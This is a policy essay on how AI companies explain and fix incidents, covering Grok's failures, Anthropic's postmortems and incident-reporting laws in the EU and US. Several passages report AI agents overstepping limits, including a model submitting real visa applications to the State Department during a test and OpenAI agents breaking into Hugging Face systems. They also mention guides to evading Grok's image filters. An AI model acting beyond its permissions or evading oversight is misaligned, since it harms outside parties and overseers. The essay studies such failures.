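Incidents were no more likely to get a response when the responsible organisation was known. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses, because victims, schools and politicians responded instead. Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm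 to users, though two cases from one company are weak evidence. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation.

None of this measures how often companies fix the cause of an incident. The database depends on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, so it may miss an explanation posted on a company's own website. It counts any acknowledgment of the incident by the company as a response, even if the company doesn't explain what went wrong or what will change. The data fields that Richards and colleagues describe cover the people harmed, the developer, the deployer and the press reports, but not changes to the system or checks on whether those changes worked.

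The outlook had not improved much a year later. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on the eight years since he began work on the database. He had expected companies and governments to collect and share their own records, but writes that this has not happened in the way he hoped.

A few companies do publish detailed accounts, though, and these can be judged by what cause the company named, what it changed, which causes it didn't address, what evidence it published of the change's effect, and whether the problem recurred. The three cases here are the repeated failures of xAI's chatbot Grok and two postmortems by Anthropic. The later postmortem, from April 2026, is about Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and it also shows how well the fixes in the earlier one lasted.

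### Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking, and xAI reversed it. In May, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its review process, and didn't name the person responsible.

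Both accounts may well be true. Blaming someone who rewrote a live product's prompt is also a less clear blame shift than pointing to a chatbot's terms of use, because that person has power over what the product does. But a root cause was that one person could change what Grok told a very large audience without a second person's approval. In February, xAI undid the edit but left that cause in place, and less than three months later somebody made another unapproved edit.

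xAI's remedies in May were better. The company promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The checks addressed the root cause, and publishing the prompts let outsiders inspect them.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and gave a fairly specific cause. It said an update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions had brought back old ones for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok echoed extremist users as a result. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

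This account explains the trigger well, but not why an instruction to be blunt was enough to make the model praise Hitler, or how the update passed the checks promised in May. The published prompts complicate the account a little, because they show that xAI told Grok about two days before the posts not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then deleted the line as the posts spread. Outsiders could see this only because xAI had kept its promise to publish the prompts.

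The next failure had a different trigger. From late December 2025, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

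X first responded by warning its users. It said anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that X also said it was removing illegal content and suspending accounts. As a remedy for the product, this was a blame shift. X was right that people who ask for such pictures are responsible for asking, but they had no control over whether Grok complied, and punishing them afterward doesn't help the person in the photograph.

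X's later measures did change the product. Around 9 January 2026, X let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account, so fewer people could make the pictures, but the account could still produce them. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it had blocked the account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

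Outside checks since then have had mixed results. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, along with publicly available guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The pictures may have been posted before January, so they are stronger evidence of poor removal than of a failed block. The guides are more worrying. The website is also separate from the Grok account on X, so a block on one does not necessarily cover the other.

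The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), crediting Reuters, reported in October that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The claim seems to refer to tests Reuters journalists ran early in the year, soon after the January restrictions. If so, it is good evidence that those restrictions were incomplete, but weak evidence about Grok in October, when Ofcom disclosed that X had introduced further restrictions.

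No regulator has yet published a finding on what caused the failure. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open and now limited to illegal content. Ofcom did find that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X under specific conditions, but said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem immediately when told. British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

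The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. In an opinion piece based on her forthcoming study, Vergnolle points to two causes that blocking certain images would not remove. EU law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports so far mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's team for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the press reports are right, the team's size would help explain why nobody stopped an image editor that would undress strangers, even though people were bound to try it.

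Whether the image scandal counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly the class of incidents is defined. If the class is unapproved prompt edits, xAI had one recurrence, in May 2025, and its later fix may have worked. If the class is changes that reached the public without adequate checks for foreseeable harm, Grok had four such failures in about ten months. The wider class is more useful here because xAI's remedies have mostly addressed the individual triggers, which have little else in common.

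### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began complaining that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The bugs overlapped for about ten days.

The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

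The second bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips, sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third is the most instructive because an earlier patch had been hiding it. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then choosing among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. With certain combinations of settings, a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, made this method return the wrong list, sometimes without the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that this token occasionally went missing and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought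 they had fixed the root cause. They had fixed only a related problem with numerical precision, so removing the workaround exposed the fault in the approximate method.

Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed, and began working with the compiler's developers on the fault. The replacement is a root-cause fix in the strict sense because the software no longer uses the faulty operation, so no combination of settings can trigger the fault.

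Anthropic also explains openly in the postmortem why nobody caught the bugs sooner. Its tests didn't detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared. Each bug produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected the rise with that day's traffic change.

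In response, Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous testing on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for stray foreign characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed an "apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. He thought the company relied too much on broad evaluations of the model. His criticism is fair for the third bug, since a unit test could have compared the approximate list with the exact one. But that bug appeared only under some conditions, depending on which operations ran before and after it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a test of that piece alone might have passed. A unit test of the token software would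 not have caught the misrouted messages either.

Anthropic published no figures on answer quality before and after the repairs. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), also shows that a first announcement can need revision. On 9 September the company reported two bugs and called both resolved. Three days later it added another affected model, and by the 17th it described three bugs. By its own dates, it did not finish rolling out the routing fix until the 18th.

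### Claude Code in spring 2026

Less than six months later, users were complaining again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons before acting in Claude Code, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

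On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. Claude therefore kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

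On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problems. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop when the word-limit line was in place. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

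The new faults were in the product built on top of the systems that had failed in 2025. None of the 2025 bugs had returned, and Anthropic said it could immediately confirm that those systems were working properly. That is some evidence that the earlier fixes helped, though only Anthropic's word supports it.

But detection was slow for much the same reasons as before. Overlapping changes affected different users at different times, so the result looked like random decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problem. The deletion bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and full trials of the product, which somewhat weakens Hearn's argument that unit tests were what was missing in 2025. The 2025 remedies had improved the testing of one layer, but it was still hard to tell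 a real decline from ordinary complaints.

Anthropic's new promises address this more directly. The company has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, have more employees use the public version, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. The last promise has a gap, because it applies only if someone recognises that a change might reduce quality, and the deletion change was supposed to be a harmless saving.

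All three changes were meant to save time or computing, a shared cause that the postmortem doesn't discuss. The company was short of computing capacity that spring, judging by a statement quoted in Fortune (2026) that more would come online in the following months. Making such changes during a shortage isn't necessarily wrong, and users had asked for shorter waits. But a company under that pressure will keep making them, and each could damage quality.

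Anthropic published one direct test of a remedy. It reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, adding related code from other parts of the company. The newer Opus 4.7 model found the bug, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is more than most postmortems offer, but like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, it tests the remedy only on a case that was already known. The result would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had mixed the faulty code with harmless changes and reported how often the reviewer flagged them by mistake.

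The outside check on this incident came almost entirely from users, and Anthropic says their reports allowed it to find the problems. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says the company "silently degraded" the product for seven weeks. "Silently" isn't quite fair to the first change, which Anthropic explained in a message inside the product. LeadDev's main criticism, that developers needed warnings during the trouble, is harder to answer, since many of them had spent those weeks assuming the fault was theirs.

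| Question | Grok, 2025–26 | Claude, September 2025 | Claude Code, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cause did the company name? | Unapproved prompt edits, then old instructions, then users' requests | Three infrastructure bugs and insensitive tests | A default setting, a deletion bug and a prompt line, all missed by tests |
| What did it change? | Prompt review and publication; removal of old code; successive limits on images | Correct routing, an exact method for choosing tokens, tests on the live service | Reversed two changes and fixed the bug; wider tests; gradual releases |
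| Which causes may remain? | Weak checks before release; a very small safety team | Poor detection of faults outside the infrastructure | Pressure to save computing; savings that nobody recognises as risky |
| What evidence of effect did it publish? | Apparently no test results | A statement that the faults had ended | One repeat of a code review |
| Did the trouble recur? | Yes, with new triggers | Not the same bugs, but similar delays in detection | Not known |

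### What a postmortem leaves out

Companies decide which incidents get a postmortem, and they tend to give the most detail where the harm was mild. Anthropic described a compiler fault at length, and OpenAI was just as open about its models' references to goblins. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update is a partial exception, because that model could do real harm. X had to explain the Grok failure to Ofcom by 9 January 2026 and met the deadline. A member of the public requested X's reply under freedom of information law, but Ofcom said it could not disclose it. The reply may explain the failure, but nobody outside X and Ofcom can assess it.

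The tests behind a postmortem usually stay private too. In its April postmortem, Anthropic doesn't identify the evaluation that fell by 3%, give its size, or say how many others it ran. If a company runs 20 evaluations and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a drop when nothing is wrong. Anthropic was right to act on the drop, because it appeared with two different models, which makes a false alarm less likely, and removing one line of a prompt is easy. But an outsider can't tell how much of the users' trouble that line caused. The 2025 postmortem gave figures for how many people the routing bug affected, but the April one gives none for any of the changes it covers. Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the causes "in full", which overstates what it published.

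Unannounced changes also make fixes hard to verify. A tester who finds that a chatbot now refuses a dangerous request can't tell whether the cause is the announced fix, a new model or a recently added filter. Checking the model's name isn't enough. Claude Code offered Opus 4.6 on both 3 and 5 March 2026, but Anthropic changed how long it reasoned by default between those dates. Researchers often test models through the API, which programmers use to connect to a model directly, and none of the three changes affected the API. An outside laboratory that tested Opus 4.6 that way would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were complaining.

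It is also hard to find out whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic's two postmortems list many but give no deadlines. A simple improvement is to publish updates on each promise. The developers of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many companies' models, did this after a 2026 fault lost users' cached data. Under each promised change in their report, they later added a dated note with a reference to the public code, so anyone could see which changes were unfinished. By 21 July, they had finished a weekly load test, while a long simulated session was still in progress.

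### The reasons for withholding detail

Companies have three serious reasons to say less than outsiders want, and they apply to different parts of a postmortem.

Security is mainly a reason to keep secret how a defence works. If X published the exact rules Grok uses to refuse photo edits, people would use them to find wording that gets through, and guides to evading the limits already circulate. That risk justifies keeping the rules secret, or delaying their publication until a stronger defence is in place, but it hardly justifies withholding the date of a change, the number of attempts X blocked, or the share of a tester's requests that still succeeded.

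For most incidents, privacy prevents a company from publishing example conversations, but it can still publish totals. Anthropic's privacy limits on its own engineers slowed the investigation in 2025, though most users would probably accept the delay. The company still published how widely the routing bug had spread on each platform, without revealing anyone's conversation. When an incident involves very few people, even a summary might identify somebody.

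Lawsuits are the hardest reason to dismiss. McGregor argues that plaintiffs need a written record of harm, because a claim for damages has to begin with a harm. A court can order a company to hand over its internal analysis, so the companies best able to explain a failure have the most reason not to write the explanation down. He cites a jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic. The public still lacks an explanation of how Grok's failures happened.

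McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, and it is more realistic than asking companies to confess. But it would do little for outsiders. Engineers may receive a requirement to "block edits of type X" without the reason for it, and another developer with the same weakness would learn nothing.

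Fear of lawsuits also explains why the most detailed postmortems concern incidents in which nobody was hurt. It is a much less convincing reason for not reporting progress on a public promise. If a company has announced a new release test, a plaintiff gains little from learning three months later that the test is running, but would gain more from learning that it isn't.

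## What the law requires of AI developers after an incident

The AI incident laws in force in December 2026 mostly require companies to notify a government office, although a law could also require them to disclose what they leave out of their postmortems. Useful points of comparison between these laws are what a developer must report and how soon, whether it must analyse the causes, whether it must state a corrective measure, whether anyone checks that measure, and whether the public learns the result. European rules have the strongest requirements on causes and corrections, but no rule now in force requires an official to confirm that a fix worked.

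### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general models. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are safety parts of products that Annex I covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

*Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident, as Sidhu and colleagues set out. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

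The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This requirement resembles the accident investigator's rule about preserving the scene but is weaker. A company could argue that an emergency patch, like OpenAI's late-night edit to ChatGPT's system prompt, is a repair and not an investigation. The requirement also doesn't oblige the provider to keep a copy of the old version, and without one nobody can rerun the incident.

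The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system. This time limit suits an emergency, but the authority has no later deadline for checking whether the repair is still working.

Hardly any of this binds companies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*.

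It is less clear whether the postponement moves Article 73 itself. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, and an online edition of the Act still gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the postponed provisions as those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Article 73's duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until those provisions take effect. For most companies, the duty probably starts in December 2027.

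The guidance also seems unfinished. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template in 2025 and took comments until 7 November that year. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS. After a failure like Grok's, a regulator applying this ban can test whether the system still produces such images, which is easier than determining whether the company found the right cause.

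### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models, so Article 55 of the Act already applies. It covers models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Because the Act says "possible", a company could report corrective measures without carrying them out.

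The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the AI Office the chain of events behind an incident, a root cause analysis, and an account of what they have done or intend to do in response. Their first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

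This is the closest AI law comes to a transport investigator's open file. The main difference is that the NTSB decides when to close its file, whereas under the Code the company first decides that its own incident is resolved. The AI Office can ask questions and has had the power to fine these providers since August 2026, but the Code doesn't require it to rule on each fix.

The Code also gives little guidance on how to find root causes. Ezell and colleagues objected that, as of the third draft, the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final version specifies some of what the analysis should include, such as the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. A company could cover all of these without mentioning a rushed launch or an understaffed safety team. Under the Code, for example, OpenAI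 could have described its sycophantic update in detail but left out who overruled the testers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign, so it must comply with Article 55 another way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. A model trained with less falls outside the law, however capable it is. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

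- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the causes or say what it will change.

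These definitions exclude most of the incidents that companies have had to fix so far. Suppose the grandmother who asked the chatbot about a twelve-kilo patient had given the child the dose, and it had damaged the child's liver. The EU's definition would probably cover this, because it includes serious harm to one person's health that a system causes indirectly. California's would not, because its catastrophic risks start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

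The threshold has already excluded a serious case. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. If nobody was hurt, that follows fairly directly from the definitions, although it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the EU.

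SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary of the incidents each year. Only a few companies build the models SB 53 covers, so hiding which company was involved will probably require leaving out the cause and the fix as well.

SB 53 can regulate fixes indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents. If a company promised in its framework to test every fix before closing an incident and didn't, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, though a company can avoid this risk by promising very little.

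New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered only incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended version adopts California's definition of an incident. Developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Officials will hear about incidents sooner, but the first report is even less likely to include a useful account of the causes.

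### What Washington demands

The United States has no federal statute on AI incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

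The statement followed an incident at Anthropic, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring can overlook an incident for months without missing a deadline.

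The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents and remedy the harm. It also expected "concrete safeguards" against repeats and said that the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement left the penalties and the means of enforcement unclear. The statement also cited no statute. Its demands are broader than SB 53's because they cover any incident and mention the fix, but they are much weaker as law.

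The task force later put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies published incident practices in October, but these are voluntary. The six companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could also check fixes if their contracts let them examine past incidents and publish what they find.

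### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 take different approaches to AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is meant to support learning from incidents through confidential reports. Developers would have seven days to report incidents such as a model evading oversight or trying to copy its own weights. The report would include any known safeguard failure and "other relevant causal or contextual information". Supplemental reports would describe the steps the developer was taking to reduce the risk.

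The bill would also cover near misses, which most of these laws leave out. A developer would have to report an event if it was reasonably likely to cause serious harm and only luck or someone outside the company prevented that harm.

In return, companies would get a lot of protection. The public could not obtain the reports, and nobody could use them as evidence against the company in court. Governments could not use them to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary of Commerce could issue subpoenas and require corrective action, but only to enforce the Act, which is about reporting. The bill's only example of corrective action is producing missing records.

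The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on auditors. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The bill's definition of such an incident resembles California's but covers stolen weights and loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified. The incident report would require as little information as California's unless regulators added to it.

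The auditing rules are more promising. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. To get its licence, the organisation would need a procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action".

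The bill also gives these auditors a strong reason to be specific. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to make it was to blame. A recommendation as vague as "improve safety testing" would make that hard to show.

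Neither bill is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version and two newer proposals. The most ambitious, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably test a fix themselves. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

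### Where each regime stops

| Regime and status | What to report, and when | Causes? | Corrective measure? | Does anyone check it? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73; in practice probably from December 2027 | Serious incidents; 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Yes, and the provider must take it | Authorities can, but need not confirm that it worked | No |
| EU Article 55 with the Code; in force | Serious incidents; 2 to 15 days, then updates | Yes, for signatories | Yes | The AI Office can ask; the company decides when the incident is resolved | No |
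| SB 53; in force | Critical safety incidents; 15 days or 24 hours | No | No | No | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Same incidents; 72 hours | No | No | No | Yearly report from a state office |
| White House statement; no statute behind it | Any incident; immediately | Not mentioned | Yes | No procedure | The company should tell the public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act; bill | Dangerous behaviour, capabilities and near misses; 7 days | Yes, if known | Yes, in later reports | Only the reporting | No |
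| FRONTIER Act, July text; bill | Critical safety incidents; 72 or 24 hours | Not in the incident report | Auditors recommend it | Licensed auditors, at the largest developers | Anonymised yearly summary; redacted compliance audits |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's duties after an incident end once it has reported the incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also covers corrective action, and the requirements in the EU's Code of Practice continue until the company considers the incident resolved. Only the FRONTIER Act would explicitly assign someone outside the company to assess whether it had carried out a correction, and only for catastrophic risks. American car safety law already goes further, since NHTSA can revisit whether a recall repair worked.

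The laws also differ in who receives the information. A European regulator may soon have a root cause analysis, a description of the fix and monthly updates on an incident that the public knows about only from a blog post. That is better than only the company having them, but it doesn't help other developers.

No authority seems to have publicly penalised an AI developer under any of these incident provisions. This is weak evidence of whether companies comply, because Article 73 has barely begun to apply, the RAISE Act doesn't apply yet, and SB 53 has such a high threshold that there may have been nothing to enforce. The Hugging Face case is the most informative test so far. It led to limited, voluntary investigations, and GovAI notes that even the EU's rules, under which OpenAI had notified the authorities, don't require an independent external investigation.

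### Whether developers should have to do more

Developers have a fair complaint about duplicate reporting. From January, one incident could require a report to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the AI Office on a third timetable, plus an immediate call to the White House. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the original FRONTIER Act partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. Duplication is mainly a reason for governments to accept one another's forms, which should still require developers to describe the fix.

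Early public disclosure can also do harm. A company that must explain an incident within three days will often have to correct itself later, as Anthropic did over its infrastructure bugs, and details published before a repair can help attackers. Neither objection applies to a private report of test results three months later.

One reason for further duties is that companies now decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts it. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies they had breached, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A law that requires a report but no follow-up may even make matters worse if officials and customers assume that a reported problem has been fixed. That assumption is risky, because Grok failed repeatedly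 even though xAI announced a remedy each time.

A follow-up duty would also be a fairly small burden. These laws mostly apply to companies that spend enormous sums on AI, and they cover very few incidents. A developer that has tested its fix already has the results, so the duty would mainly add work for developers that haven't, which are the ones it is meant to reach.

Lawsuits remain the hardest problem, and governments have begun to address it. Under the European Commission's template for general-purpose models, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from seeking the report. Moran's bill would, while leaving victims free to prove their case with evidence obtained independently. This protection makes sense for a candid analysis of causes but less sense for a later statement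 that a fix is finished, and the bill would protect both equally. A company could wrongly tell the government that it had repaired a fault, and the people later harmed by that fault could not use the statement against it.

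## Designing a public record of AI fixes

The AI incident laws now in force don't require anyone to keep a public file on whether a company's fix worked. Creating one means deciding who investigates, which incidents qualify, what investigators may examine, whether their recommendations are binding, who checks the result, how much to publish, and who pays. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed answers to most of these questions but have said very little about checking fixes.

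Public catalogues of AI incidents are the closest thing today to a public record of fixes. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase found only two that tried to cover every kind of AI harm: the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both relied on press reports submitted by the public, and they classified incidents differently, which made their data hard to combine. A catalogue's editors can record that a company announced a fix, but they can't make the company hand over test results.

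### The main proposals

Dixon and Frase want to combine three kinds of reporting: mandatory company reports of certain incidents, voluntary company reports of others, and reports of harm from members of the public. An independent agency would look for the root causes of significant incidents and recommend safety rules. The case for combining all three comes partly from health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents. American states also adopted a common list of reportable hospital errors in different ways, which made a national dataset hard to build.

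Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a narrower and much stricter system. Before releasing a leading model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours after discovering it to tell a government agency. The agency could examine the model and its logs and order every relevant developer to change its procedures.

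Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack. A developer finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to staff of the electricity grid, and reports this six hours later. The developer had claimed in its case that its safeguards would prevent such use. After 20 days, with the danger contained, the agency begins its analysis and discovers a new trick for getting past the developer's filter. It builds tests from similar inputs and makes developers run them before each release. In the example these changes prevent similar attacks, but a real agency would have to check whether they did.

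In 2026, the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, made a proposal to Utah's AI policy office, which exempts some companies from state rules while it monitors how their products perform. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate harm from generative AI. They would look for root causes, as aviation investigators do, rather than take enforcement action. Participating companies would pledge to publish the findings.

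The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025. It recommends national incident databases, with compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. It warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them".

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would have five members and the power to subpoena witnesses.

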